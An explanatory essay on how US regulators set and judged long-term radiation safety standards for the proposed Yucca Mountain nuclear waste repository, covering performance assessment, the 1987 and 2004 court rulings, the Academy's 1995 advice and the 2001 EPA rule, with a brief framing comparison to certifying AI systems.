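# Yucca Mountain: demonstrating the safety of a nuclear waste repository for up to a million years, and the comparison with certifying AI systems

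## The repository, the hazard and why no test could settle its safety

Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic rock in the Nevada desert, about 100 miles (160 km) northwest of Las Vegas. The United States government planned to bury used fuel from nuclear power stations and waste from its weapons programme there. Before building anything, the Department of Energy had to show that people living near the mountain would receive only small doses of radiation for 10,000 years after the repository closed. After a lawsuit, the period was extended to one million years. The department applied for permission to build in June 2008, but regulators never ruled on the application. No waste has been buried in the mountain.

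Nobody can run a test that lasts 10,000 years, so the department relied on computer models, the measurements used in them, and the judgment of specialists where measurements were lacking. Regulators now face a related difficulty with AI systems, whose developers are asked to show how a system will behave in situations no test has covered.

### The waste and how long it lasts

Reactor fuel starts as ceramic pellets of enriched uranium, each about the size of a pencil eraser. Manufacturers seal hundreds of pellets into a metal tube, called a fuel rod, and bundle the rods into assemblies. Inside the reactor the uranium atoms split, which releases heat and leaves behind a mixture of new radioactive elements. After about five years an assembly no longer produces power efficiently, and operators remove it. The fuel, now called spent fuel, is still solid but hot and dangerously radioactive. Operators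 keep it in pools of water, which cool it and shield the workers, and later move some of it into casks of steel and concrete.

Vincent Ialenti, an anthropologist and former Department of Energy official, writes in *What America Owes The Nuclear Future* that the United States has about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel, spread over 39 states and growing by about 2,000 tonnes a year. Weapons production left a smaller amount of high-level waste, the residue from dissolving spent fuel to extract plutonium and uranium. Much of it is liquid, which the government plans to melt into glass before disposal.

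A radioactive element decays at a fixed rate, which physicists express as its half-life: the time in which half of any given amount disappears. After a time *t*, the share left of an element with half-life *T* is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/*T*. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of a little over 24,000 years, as Ialenti notes. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), gave the half-lives of two other elements destined for the mountain as over two million years (neptunium-237) and seventeen million years (iodine-129). The formula then gives these shares, leaving aside whatever the decay of other elements adds:

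| Element | Half-life (years) | Left after 10,000 years | Left after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 24,000 | 75% | practically none |
| Neptunium-237 | 2 million | 99.7% | 71% |
| Iodine-129 | 17 million | over 99.9% | 96% |

So 10,000 years is a short time for this material. But an element that decays slowly also gives off less radiation per atom each year. The most intense radiation comes from short-lived products and fades first. The remaining material is less radioactive, lasts more or less indefinitely on any human scale, and is harmful mainly when people swallow or inhale it. Underground disposal therefore aims to isolate the waste, keeping it solid, dry and away from people while it decays.

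### Three agencies and one site

In 1982 Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which made the federal government responsible for permanent disposal and charged the nuclear utilities a fee to pay for it. The Act divided the work among three agencies, so the one that builds the repository does not set the safety standard or judge whether the repository meets it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limit on radiation. The Department of Energy chooses a site, applies for the licence, and designs, builds and runs the repository. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also licenses power reactors, judges whether the department has shown that its repository will stay within the EPA's limit. The NRC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2001), bars the department from starting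 construction without an authorization and from bringing in waste without a licence.

The Act originally required the department to compare sites. It had to nominate at least five, recommend three of them to the President, and then study all three in depth. It picked Deaf Smith County in Texas, Hanford in Washington state, and Yucca Mountain. By 1987 the parallel studies had become expensive and slow, and Congress amended the Act to confine the work to Yucca Mountain. Ialenti also cites political pressure as a reason, and records the amendment's nickname, the "Screw Nevada Bill". The amendment changed the technical question from which of three sites was best to whether Yucca Mountain met a fixed limit, and the department had to show that it did despite Nevada's opposition.

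### The design

The law capped the repository at 70,000 tonnes, less than the spent fuel now in storage. About nine-tenths would be commercial spent fuel and the rest defence waste. The Department of Energy's *The National Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2008) describes the design that went to the NRC. Lines of waste packages would lie in 42 miles (68 km) of parallel tunnels, each 18 feet (5.5 m) across and about 250 feet (76 m) from the next. The layout also had to spread out the heat from the waste.

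The tunnels would lie about 1,000 feet (300 m) below the surface and about 1,000 feet above the water table, the level below which water fills every pore and crack in the rock. The Department of Energy's environmental impact statement gives lower guaranteed minimums of 660 feet below the surface and 530 feet above the water table. The site's main attraction was that the tunnels would be above the water table, where the rock holds little water to corrode metal, dissolve waste and carry it away.

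The engineers planned several layers of protection around the waste. The fuel itself is a ceramic that dissolves slowly. It would sit in a sealed canister, inside a waste package with a stainless steel inner vessel and an outer shell of corrosion-resistant nickel alloy. A titanium drip shield above the packages would keep off dripping water and falling rock. The invert beneath them, a support structure partly surrounded with crushed volcanic rock, would slow anything that leaked.

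The NRC requires both natural and engineered barriers and explains why in its rule. Geologists can read a record of thousands to millions of years in the rock, but they disagree about how to interpret it. Engineers can specify a metal shell far more exactly than anyone can describe a mountain, but they have little experience of complex structures that have lasted more than a few hundred years. With both kinds of barrier, a mistake about one need not make the repository fail. But the barriers are not independent, because a wetter mountain would also be harsher on the metal.

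### From rain to a well

The main way the waste could reach people begins with rain. About 7.5 inches (190 mm) of rain and snow fall on the mountain each year, and most of it runs off, evaporates or is taken up by desert plants. The Department of Energy expected at most about 16 inches a year even if glaciers returned to North America.

The remaining water sinks into the tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash more than ten million years ago. The department estimated that in most places water would take thousands of years to reach the tunnels. That estimate depends on how the water travels. Water seeps slowly through the pores of the rock, but the tuff is also fractured, and the EPA pointed out in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) that fractures could carry contaminants faster, both above and below the water table.

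Water that reaches the tunnel tends to flow around it through the rock. Some may drip in, but the drip shield should divert it until the shield fails. After that, water can reach the package and corrode it, enter through a hole, and begin to dissolve the waste. The contaminated water then drains through the invert into the rock below, where minerals hold back some elements more than others, and eventually reaches the water table.

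From there the groundwater flows roughly south-southeast, through volcanic rock and then gravel, towards the farming community of Amargosa Valley. People there pump it up to drink and to water crops that they eat. The EPA expected the contamination to travel in a fairly narrow stream, with little of the dilution a big river would provide. The basin is also closed, so the water ends in the desert without reaching Las Vegas. Few people would therefore be at risk, but they might draw the most contaminated water, so the EPA set its limit for an individual rather than capping the total harm to a large population.

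That person is hypothetical, and the rules call him or her the reasonably maximally exposed individual. They place the home about 11 miles (18 km) south of the repository and assume the diet and habits of people in Amargosa Valley today. The EPA told the department to vary the climate, the geology and the movement of water over time, but to hold society, technology and human biology as they are now. No one could have defended a forecast of how people will live in Nevada 8,000 years from now, so the agency set these assumptions by rule. The resulting dose therefore applies to a well-defined but slightly artificial case.

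Besides water, the department had to consider earthquakes, a volcanic eruption through the tunnels, and people drilling into the repository long after everyone has forgotten it.

### What a dose means

American regulators measure doses in millirem (mrem), a unit of radiation's effect on the body that weights each organ by its sensitivity. One hundred millirem equal one millisievert, the international unit. In its 2001 rule, the EPA put natural background radiation in the United States at about 300 mrem a year, roughly two-thirds of it from radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground. A chest X-ray adds about 10 mrem, according to the Department of Energy.

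The EPA's web page *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* lists dose limits of 15 mrem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 mrem a year from then until one million years. The lower limit is a twentieth of what a typical American receives from natural sources.

To convert dose into risk, the EPA assumed that the chance of radiation causing cancer rises in proportion to the dose, so even a tiny dose carries a tiny risk. The agency estimated that if 100,000 people each received 100 mrem, five or six would eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation, in addition to about 20,000 who would die of cancer anyway. At that rate, a person who receives 15 mrem over a year has about a nine in a million chance of developing a fatal cancer from it. According to an uncertainty analysis that the EPA cited, the true risk could be 50% higher or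 nearly five times lower, and the agency conceded that doses this low might do no harm. Surveys of patients are unlikely to settle the question, because cancers caused by radiation are the same as other cancers.

### Calculating what nobody can observe

Two terms recur throughout the history of the project. The compliance period is the span after closure for which the applicant must show that doses stay within the limit. A performance assessment is the calculation meant to show it. Under the NRC's definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, the department has to identify everything that might affect the repository and estimate how probable each thing is, work out what each would do to the barriers, and then estimate the dose to the imaginary person, with every outcome weighted by its probability. In simplified form, the expected dose in year *t* is

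D(*t*) = p₁D₁(*t*) + p₂D₂(*t*) + … + pₙDₙ(*t*),

where each p is the probability of one possible course of events and each D is the dose that would follow from it. To take invented numbers: if an eruption had one chance in a thousand of having happened by some date, and would then give the person 500 mrem a year, it would contribute half a millirem to the sum. The department may leave out events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years.

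The half millirem in that example is an average weighted by probability, and nobody would actually receive that dose from the eruption. A person would receive either no dose from the volcano or, if it erupted, a thousand times that amount. A low expected dose can therefore include very bad outcomes if they are improbable enough, so the result can be no more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate it.

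The repository's safety has to be calculated rather than tested, most obviously because no test could last long enough. The D.C. Circuit observed that people have recorded their history for only about 5,000 years. The first compliance period, 10,000 years, was twice that long, and the later one, a million years, is 200 times as long. By 2008 the Department of Energy had spent nearly 30 years on experiments at the mountain and on the design, which is about 0.3% of the first period and 0.003% of the second.

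Scientists can still test parts of the system. They can corrode a strip of alloy in hot brine, or heat a block of tuff and watch where the moisture goes, and they ran experiments on water, chemistry and rock mechanics in alcoves of the tunnel that the department did dig. But they can use a few years of laboratory corrosion to predict the state of a package after 100,000 years only if the same process continues at a rate that someone knows how to extrapolate. Nor do tests on separate parts show how the whole system will behave after heat, water, rock and metal have acted on one another for millennia. A manufacturer can run a thousand valves until they break and count the failures, but the department could not do that with repositories because there is only one Yucca Mountain. It described its models as a way to test theories about things that are "impossible to experiment on directly".

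Monitoring the real repository could not have settled its safety either. The NRC requires the department to monitor conditions underground while it loads the waste, and to keep the waste retrievable for at least 50 years from the start of loading. The department designed the tunnels so that they could stay open for more than a century. Such monitoring could expose a bad early mistake, such as far more water in the tunnels than expected, but it could not confirm the dose. If the barriers worked even moderately well, no radioactive material would reach the well for a very long time, and a repository that would exceed the limit in 50,000 years could look the same in its first century as one that never would. The monitoring programme also stops when the department seals the repository, which is when the compliance period begins.

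## The first 10,000-year standard and the 1987 lawsuit

Because the case for a repository would rest on a calculation, regulators had to decide what the Department of Energy should calculate, how far ahead, and how certain the result had to be. The EPA started work on a standard after President Ford ordered a larger waste programme in 1976. It finished in 1985, when Yucca Mountain was still only one of the candidate sites, so the standard covered any repository in the country, whether in salt, granite, basalt or volcanic tuff. Congress had set a deadline of January 1984, which the agency missed. The Natural Resources Defense Council and four other environmental groups sued over the delay, and the EPA issued the rule under a settlement with them. People in the field usually call it 40 CFR Part 191, after its place in the federal code.

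### Counting releases instead of doses

The main part of the rule capped the total amount of radioactive material that could escape over 10,000 years. The EPA explained in the Federal Register (1985) that material had escaped once it reached the "accessible environment". This meant the atmosphere, the land surface, rivers, lakes and oceans, and any rock or groundwater outside a controlled area around the waste. The controlled area could extend at most 5 km from the waste and cover at most 100 square kilometres. The EPA treated the rock inside it as part of the repository, so it set no limit on the contamination of most groundwater there.

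The agency capped the amounts released because it thought that a dose limit alone would encourage dilution. A developer could meet a dose limit by burying waste near a large river, where far more people would be exposed, each to a very small dose. Amounts released are also easier to project than doses, because the applicant does not have to predict the concentration in every well.

To set the caps, the EPA began with a target: the waste from 100,000 tonnes of reactor fuel should cause no more than 1,000 premature deaths from cancer in 10,000 years, or one every ten years on average. For each radioactive element it estimated how many curies would cause 1,000 deaths if they reached the environment. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) It divided the result by 100 to get an allowance per 1,000 tonnes of fuel, and rounded to the nearest power of ten because the calculations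 were so approximate. An applicant then scales the allowance up to the size of the repository. For a few of the elements, and supposing 70,000 tonnes of ordinary spent fuel, the limits come out as follows:

| Element | Limit per 1,000 tonnes (curies) | Limit for 70,000 tonnes (curies) |
|---|---|---|
| Thorium-230 | 10 | 700 |
| Plutonium-239 | 100 | 7,000 |
| Iodine-129 | 100 | 7,000 |
| Carbon-14 | 100 | 7,000 |
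| Technetium-99 | 10,000 | 700,000 |

A real leak would contain a mixture, so the applicant divides the release of each element by its limit and adds up the fractions:

R = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + … + Qₙ/Lₙ,

where each Q is the amount released over 10,000 years and each L is the limit for that element. The release is within the limit if R is no more than 1. A release of 3,500 curies of plutonium-239, for example, would use up half the allowance and leave half for everything else.

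The EPA gave two reasons for choosing 1,000 deaths. First, the target looked achievable, because the agency's models of several types of repository projected between about ten deaths and a little over a hundred. Second, uranium ore in the ground also leaks radioactive material into groundwater, and the agency estimated that the ore would have caused 10 to 100,000 deaths over the same period if nobody had mined it. The EPA described 1,000 as no higher than the midpoint of that range. It is the midpoint when counting in powers of ten, but the average of the two ends is about 50,000.

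A range that wide does little to justify 1,000 over 100 or 10,000. Some commenters also objected that a natural risk isn't automatically an acceptable one, and that a repository might move the risk from one place to another. A subcommittee of the EPA's Science Advisory Board, its panel of outside scientists, instead thought the target too strict compared with other risks that society accepts. It recommended relaxing the target at least tenfold, but the EPA kept it. The EPA seems to have based its choice mostly on what repositories could achieve, since it wrote that it might have chosen a considerably different standard if they had performed less well. It also warned readers not to treat the 1,000 deaths as a forecast, because the figure was a speculative calculation, useful mainly for comparing one risk with another.

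### The exceedance curve

Nobody can predict exactly how much radioactive material will escape, so the EPA put its limits in terms of probability. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements*, the chance of exceeding the limits over 10,000 years (R > 1) has to be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limits (R > 10) has to be less than 1 in 1,000.

To show this, an applicant runs a performance assessment that gives a value of R, instead of a dose, for each possible course of events. The applicant then sorts these values by size and works out the chance of a release at least as large as each one. Here is an example with invented numbers:

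| What happens in 10,000 years | Probability | R | Chance of a release at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disturbs the repository | 0.93 | 0.02 | 1 |
| A driller strikes a waste package | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| A fault moves through the tunnels | 0.0095 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.0005 | 20 | 0.0005 |

Plotting the last column against R gives the exceedance curve, which statisticians call a complementary cumulative distribution function. It starts at 1 on the left and falls as the releases get larger. The repository in the example passes because the chance of exceeding the limits is 0.01, a tenth of what the rule permits, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limits is 0.0005, half of what it permits. But if the combination of drilling and a fault were three times as likely as the applicant thought, the second figure would be 0.0015 and the repository would fail. The result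 can therefore depend on the probability of a rare event, which is the hardest kind to estimate.

A real performance assessment would also vary the properties of the rock and the metal within their plausible ranges. The EPA's guidance let the applicant combine all these uncertainties in a single curve. This is convenient, but it mixes uncertainty about chance events, such as whether a driller will hit a package, with uncertainty about present facts, such as how fast water moves through the rock.

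The curve shows more than an expected value would, because a very large release with a small probability still appears at its right-hand end. But it doesn't show when releases happen, because a curie that escapes in year 200 counts the same as one that escapes in year 9,900.

The NRC objected to using numerical probabilities. It thought the estimates could be so uncertain that no regulator could tell whether a repository complied, and it proposed verbal categories instead. The Science Advisory Board subcommittee wanted to keep the numbers but make them much less strict. The EPA's 1982 proposal, which is preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *NRC and EPA Requirements for Postclosure Repository Performance*, had set the thresholds at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and the agency relaxed both by a factor of ten. NRC staff still expected the probabilistic standard to be a significant challenge,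 but concluded that they could apply it in a licence review.

No amount of research would produce a probability for some events. The EPA conceded in the Federal Register that nobody could calculate a "correct" chance of people accidentally drilling into a repository thousands of years from now. Instead, it said applicants need not assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years near sedimentary rock, or more than 3 elsewhere. This ceiling makes the calculation possible, but the agency had to choose a number that nobody could measure.

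The rule required only a "reasonable expectation" that the repository would meet the limits, and stated that proof, in the ordinary sense of the word, "is not to be had". The NRC had long used the phrase "reasonable assurance" in licensing, but the EPA avoided it because people had come to associate it with a level of confidence that might not suit projections over 10,000 years. The EPA also added precautions that did not depend on the calculation, such as permanent markers, several types of barrier, and monitoring after closure. Applicants could not assume that guards or maintenance would last more than 100 years. The NRC considered such precautions its own responsibility, so the two agencies agreed that the NRC would add equivalent ones to its rules for the repositories it licensed.

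### Why 10,000 years

The EPA wanted the standard to cover a period long enough to tell a good repository from a poor one. Over a few centuries almost any site would look safe, because the containers would still be holding and the groundwater would not have gone far. The agency also wanted a period short enough that major geological changes were unlikely, so that the projections would be meaningful. It judged that 10,000 years met both conditions.

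A few commenters thought the EPA should look no further than a few hundred or a thousand years, while others wanted limits for 50,000 to 500,000 years. The EPA replied that those who wanted longer periods had not suggested any way to deal with the much greater uncertainty. It also expected a repository that complied for 10,000 years to keep protecting people well beyond that. As a compromise, the Department of Energy agreed to compare the projected releases from candidate sites over 100,000 years when choosing among them. Such a comparison can be useful even when the projections themselves are inaccurate, because many of the same errors affect every site.

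These reasons concern what a calculation can do, and have little to do with when the waste stops being dangerous or when doses would be highest. They also depended partly on having several sites to compare. The 10,000-year period had been chosen to separate good sites from bad ones, but after Congress confined the work to Yucca Mountain, no other sites were left for that purpose or for the 100,000-year comparison.

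### What the court upheld and what it sent back

The EPA at first set no limit on the dose to any one person. Commenters pointed out that a repository could release little in total and still contaminate a nearby well, and the agency's own models showed that someone who drank from a well close to the waste could receive several thousand millirem (mrem) a year. The final rule therefore added an individual limit of 25 mrem a year to the whole body, or 75 mrem to any organ, but only for the first 1,000 years and only if nothing unusual disturbed the repository.

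The Natural Resources Defense Council, two other environmental groups and the states of Maine, Vermont, Minnesota and Texas challenged the rule in court. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, decided the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, in 1987.

The court rejected Minnesota's argument that the EPA had no scientific basis for choosing 10,000 years. The agency had explained its choice, and the Science Advisory Board subcommittee had found that scientists could extend their models that far "with reasonable confidence". The court also relied on a Supreme Court ruling that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. It upheld "reasonable expectation" because demanding proof that nobody could supply would be irrational, and any supposed proof would be of doubtful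 value to the regulators.

The court rejected the 1,000-year limit on individual doses. The petitioners had complained that it would expire at about the time the EPA expected serious contamination to begin. The EPA replied that 1,000 years was long enough to require good engineered barriers. It also argued that compliance over much longer periods would be hard to show, because the applicant would have to predict concentrations in every possible groundwater path for thousands of years.

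This resembles the argument that had worked for the 10,000-year period, but the EPA had undercut it by conceding that very good containers, such as copper ones, could keep individual doses within the limit for 10,000 years even at a basalt site. Some salt sites might meet the limit without special containers. With barriers like those, an applicant would hardly need to trace every groundwater path, since almost nothing would get out. The EPA had rejected these options because they would delay the programme or cost too much while doing little for the population as a whole. The First Circuit found that this reasoning did not address the limit's purpose. The agency had added the limit to protect the few people near the repository, whom the cap on total releases could not protect, but had justified its length entirely by the effect on the wider population. The judges were also disturbed that the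 limit would apparently change nothing, because the EPA expected every site under study to meet the rule without extra precautions.

They did not say that 1,000 years was wrong. They asked the agency to reconsider it or to explain it better.

The court also ruled against the EPA on drinking water. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the agency to keep "underground injection" from endangering sources of drinking water, and under that law it had set a limit of 4 mrem a year for man-made radioactive elements. The repository rule permitted 25 mrem, much of which could come from water. Nuclear utilities, which had joined the case, argued that placing sealed packages in a mine was not the kind of injection Congress had in mind. The court read the law's definition more broadly, since it covered any material that flows or moves, and radioactive material would eventually move. The judges accepted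 contamination inside the controlled area because Congress must have expected some when it chose underground disposal. Outside that area, they faulted the EPA for not explaining why it considered 4 mrem necessary in one rule and 25 mrem sufficient in another.

The court also sent back a separate rule for especially valuable groundwater because the EPA had never let the public comment on it. The judges found fault with only these parts, but they cancelled all the disposal standards, including the 10,000-year release limits they had just upheld.

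### Separate tests for the container and the rock

The NRC had meanwhile written rules of its own, known as 10 CFR Part 60. According to the NRC, it published the licensing procedures in February 1981 and the technical criteria in June 1983. An applicant had to meet the EPA's standard for the repository as a whole and also show that particular parts would perform well:

- The waste packages had to last 300 to 1,000 years with essentially no release.
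- After that, no more than one part in 100,000 of the waste could escape from the engineered barriers each year.
- Groundwater had to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the site to the accessible environment, measured as the site was before anyone put waste there.

At the maximum permitted rate, about 9% of the material would leave the engineered barriers between year 1,000 and year 10,000. The rock would then hold some of it back.

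These tests reduced how much depended on the calculation of the whole repository's performance. Predicting that a container will last 300 years still requires extrapolation, but over a far shorter period than 10,000 years and for a manufactured object. If the model of the whole repository contained a serious mistake, the applicant would at least have shown that the container was good and the groundwater slow. The NRC's staff thought the tests would help to balance traditional engineering against probabilistic analysis. The EPA also relied on the NRC's requirements for engineered barriers. It assumed that repositories would meet them when it estimated ten to a hundred or so deaths, and it cited them when it dropped a proposed rule that releases be as small as reasonably achievable.

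But fixed tests for each part can give the wrong result for the repository as a whole. A container that failed after 250 years would break the rule even in rock so dry that nothing could carry the waste away. A repository could also pass all three tests and still give a high dose to someone whose well was in the path of contaminated groundwater. The travel-time test was especially hard to apply at Yucca Mountain, because the result depends on whether one measures water moving through the pores of the tuff or down its fractures.

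When the NRC wrote separate rules for Yucca Mountain in 2001, it dropped the fixed numbers and judged the repository by the dose that all the barriers together would allow. The department still had to describe what each barrier contributed. The change gave the designers more freedom, for example to rely on a very durable package where they were less certain about the rock. It also made an independent test less likely to reveal an error in the performance assessment.

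### The carbon-14 problem

The cap on total releases caused a different problem at Yucca Mountain. Most elements in the waste need water to carry them to the surface. But carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon with a half-life of about 5,700 years, can combine with oxygen to make carbon dioxide gas. Above the water table, air fills many of the cracks in the rock, so the gas could rise through the mountain once the waste packages failed.

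The EPA's definitions made this worse. Contaminated groundwater could travel up to 5 km through the controlled area before it counted as a release. Gas counted as a release as soon as it reached the atmosphere, even directly above the waste, so it only had to cross about 300 metres of rock.

The limit for carbon-14 was 7,000 curies for 70,000 tonnes of spent fuel. By the EPA's method, releasing that much corresponds to about 700 deaths over 10,000 years, or one every 14 years. But carbon-14 released as carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere. If those deaths were spread evenly over a population of five billion, as in the late 1980s, each person's risk would be about one in 70 billion a year. At the EPA's later conversion rate, that risk corresponds to a dose of roughly 0.00002 mrem a year, less than a ten-millionth of natural background. People near the mountain would receive more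 than the average until the wind had diluted the gas.

Those 700 deaths are real only if the EPA was right to assume that even tiny doses carry a risk. In that case, a tiny risk to billions of people adds up to actual deaths, which the EPA had reason to count. But if radiation does no harm below some dose, the department could have spent a great deal on packages to contain a harmless gas. The cap could also permit a much larger dose to a few people, since a farming family might drink badly contaminated water while the total release stayed far below the limit.

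In 1992 Congress reinstated most of the cancelled disposal standards but exempted Yucca Mountain from them. The EPA later certified a repository in New Mexico under these standards, and they remained in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2015). In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress told the EPA to write a separate standard for Yucca Mountain, based on the dose to individuals.

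## The Academy's advice, the 2001 rule and the 2004 judgment

Section 801 of the Energy Policy Act also required the EPA to commission a study from the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had chartered to advise the government. The agency then had one year to issue a standard "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings and recommendations. The standard had to set the maximum annual dose that a member of the public could receive from the repository, and it would be the only standard of that kind to apply at Yucca Mountain.

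The members of Congress who settled the final text wrote, in a report that the D.C. Circuit later quoted, that they wanted the Academy to provide expert guidance and the EPA to set the standard, and that they did not mean to limit the agency's discretion. The EPA therefore had to follow the Academy's advice and also use its own judgment, but Congress had not explained what to do if the two conflicted.

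The Academy delivered its report on 1 August 1995. The EPA proposed a rule four years later and issued the final version in June 2001, almost five years after the deadline.

### What the Academy advised

The National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, appointed a committee of 15 under Robert Fri of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. The committee held five open meetings and invited more than 50 scientists and engineers to them. Its report, the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), answered three questions that Congress had written into the Act:

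| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would a limit on the dose to individuals also protect the general public? | Yes, at this site, if policy makers and the public accept that very low doses pose a negligible risk |
| Could people oversee the closed repository well enough to prevent an unreasonable risk of someone breaching it? | It is not reasonable to assume so |
| Can scientists predict how likely people are to breach the repository over 10,000 years? | No |

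The committee attached the condition to its first answer because of carbon-14. It agreed that the gas could spread through the whole atmosphere, but expected the risk to any one person to be several orders of magnitude below the risk to people near the mountain. It suggested that the EPA start by treating an extra 1 mrem a year as negligible. The old carbon-14 limit permitted a worldwide dose of roughly 0.00002 mrem a year, which is 50,000 times smaller. The committee called the cut-off a policy judgment and advised the EPA to drop the cap on total releases.

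The other two answers rest on the committee's view that nobody can forecast what future societies will know, want or be able to do. In 1985 the EPA had dealt with accidental drilling by capping the number of boreholes an applicant had to assume. The committee thought no probability of drilling was defensible, so it recommended leaving the probability out. The applicant would assume that someone drills a single borehole through a waste package and down to the groundwater, then calculate the resulting risk. If that risk stayed within the limit for an undisturbed repository, the repository would have shown some resilience.

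The committee found no scientific basis for ending the compliance period at 10,000 years "or any other value". It had seen calculations in which the risk peaked tens or hundreds of thousands of years after closure, or even later. A limit that expired before the peak would not cover the people in the greatest danger. The committee also thought that scientists could quantify the important physical processes, and put bounds on the uncertainties, for as long as the basic geology stayed stable, which at Yucca Mountain meant about a million years. It therefore recommended judging compliance at the time of peak risk within that period.

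In 1985 the EPA had looked for a period over which the calculation seemed meaningful. The committee instead asked first when the harm would be greatest, and then whether anyone could calculate that far ahead.

The Academy also argued that earthquakes and other brief events need not prevent a long-term assessment. If the highest risk depends on whether an earthquake happens rather than when, nobody has to predict its date. Suppose an earthquake of some size strikes once in 50,000 years on average. The chance of at least one in the first 10,000 years is about 18%, while over a million years one is practically certain. Extending the period can therefore make some inputs less uncertain, though it makes others, such as the state of the metal, more uncertain.

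The committee claimed only that scientists could bound the range of what might happen at the repository, not that anyone could describe its condition in year 500,000. It called a direct demonstration of compliance "out of the question" and acknowledged substantial uncertainties.

The Academy said that human activity could reasonably be extrapolated only for decades or, at most, a few hundred years, in a passage that the D.C. Circuit quoted. It advised the EPA to specify by rule who would be exposed and how, using present-day knowledge and "cautious, but reasonable, assumptions", rather than leave the applicant to invent and defend these assumptions. The million-year assessment would then estimate the dose that people living roughly as people do now would receive if they lived above the groundwater of that time.

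The committee would have preferred a limit on risk to the limit on dose that Congress had asked for. Scientists had repeatedly revised their estimates of how much harm a given dose does, partly because they kept correcting the doses they thought survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had received. A limit on risk would not need rewriting each time those estimates changed. The committee suggested an annual risk between one in a million and one in 100,000 as a starting point for the level of protection, and left the choice to the EPA. It expressed no view on whether Yucca Mountain would meet the standard.

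The committee rejected the 10,000-year limit but added in its report that the choice of a period also had "policy aspects that we have not addressed", a statement that became important in court. As an example, it said the EPA might want consistent rules for radioactive waste and other long-lived hazardous waste.

### Thomas Pigford's dissent

The committee agreed on nearly everything except whom the standard should protect. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, attached a personal statement to the National Research Council report, and Fri attached a reply. Fri explained in the preface that the dispute was about where to assume future people would live relative to the contaminated water.

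Pigford wanted the EPA to assume a subsistence farmer who drinks contaminated groundwater and grows their own food with it. Under the alternative, a probabilistic method, the applicant would estimate how people might be distributed over the area, given its terrain and other physical features, calculate how likely they were to be exposed, and average the risk over the small group most at risk.

The two methods can give very different answers for the same repository. In an invented example, a farmer with a well in the worst place would receive 300 mrem a year, but a resident has only a one in 100 chance of having such a well. The resident's expected dose is therefore 3 mrem a year. If the limit is 15 mrem a year, the repository fails under the first method and passes under the second.

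In an interview for *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain Health* (1995), Pigford objected that the probabilistic method had no scientific basis, because nobody knows how people will live 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. A contractor for the Electric Power Research Institute had illustrated the method by assuming that most residents would live near the mountain only part of the time, buy most of their food from elsewhere and seldom drill into the contaminated water. Yet subsistence farmers were already living in Amargosa Valley. Pigford estimated that the committee's approach would allow about 3,000 times more radioactivity to escape than his own.

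He also questioned the committee's motives. Early calculations for a subsistence farmer had given doses of about 1,000 mrem a year, and he said that the panel turned away from the farmer after seeing them. He put the lifetime chance of cancer at that dose at one in 30, which agrees with the EPA's conversion rate. (Over 70 years the farmer would receive 70,000 mrem, and at five or six deaths per 100,000 people for every 100 mrem, the chance of a fatal cancer is about 4%.)

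Fri replied that the real disagreement was over whether to assume that the farmer drills exactly where the contamination is worst. Most of the committee thought that assumption too extreme. Over such long periods, he said, one can devise some scenarios in which the project passes and others in which it fails.

The factor of 3,000 is Pigford's own figure and seems to depend on the contractor's assumptions, which the committee left for the EPA to accept or replace. His account of why the committee changed its mind is one member's recollection. But he identified a real tension in the report, because the committee said that nobody could forecast where people would live and then offered a method that needs a probability distribution of where they live. The subsistence farmer is also an assumption, but it is openly cautious and does not look like a forecast. According to the report's summary, a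 substantial majority thought the probabilistic method fitted the committee's criteria better, although Fri's preface presents both methods as options on which the committee, apart from Pigford, took no position.

### The 2001 rule

The EPA's rule, 40 CFR Part 197, differed from both methods the committee had described. It defined a single hypothetical person, the reasonably maximally exposed individual, living above the most contaminated part of the groundwater. Most of the committee had thought this assumption too extreme. But the person lives about 18 km from the repository and has the habits of today's rural residents, so need not grow all their food at home as Pigford's farmer does.

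The Department of Energy had to show a reasonable expectation that the repository would pass three tests for 10,000 years:

- *Individual dose.* If nothing disturbs the repository, the hypothetical person receives no more than 15 mrem a year by all routes together, including water and food.
- *Groundwater.* The water outside the controlled area stays within the EPA's limits for drinking water. For one class of radioactive elements, those that emit beta particles and photons, the limit is 4 mrem a year.
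- *Drilling.* The hypothetical person's dose stays within a set limit even if someone drills into a waste package.

The 15 mrem limit fits the Academy's advice. At the EPA's conversion rate, it corresponds to an annual risk of about nine in a million, near the top of the range the committee had suggested. The committee had also reported that countries typically allowed 10 to 30 mrem a year from high-level waste disposal.

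The groundwater test protects the water as a resource, whether or not anyone drinks it. The department had to calculate the contamination in a "representative volume" of water, roughly what a small community might pump in a year, and include the most contaminated part. The test can be stricter than the individual limit because it covers water alone and some of its limits also count the radioactivity naturally in the water.

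The controlled area could cover 300 square kilometres, up from 100 in the 1985 standard. It could still extend 5 km from the repository in most directions, but could now extend about 18 km to the south, the direction in which the groundwater flows. None of the three tests applied to water inside the controlled area, so the larger area gave contamination more time to decay and more rock to pass through before the tests applied to it.

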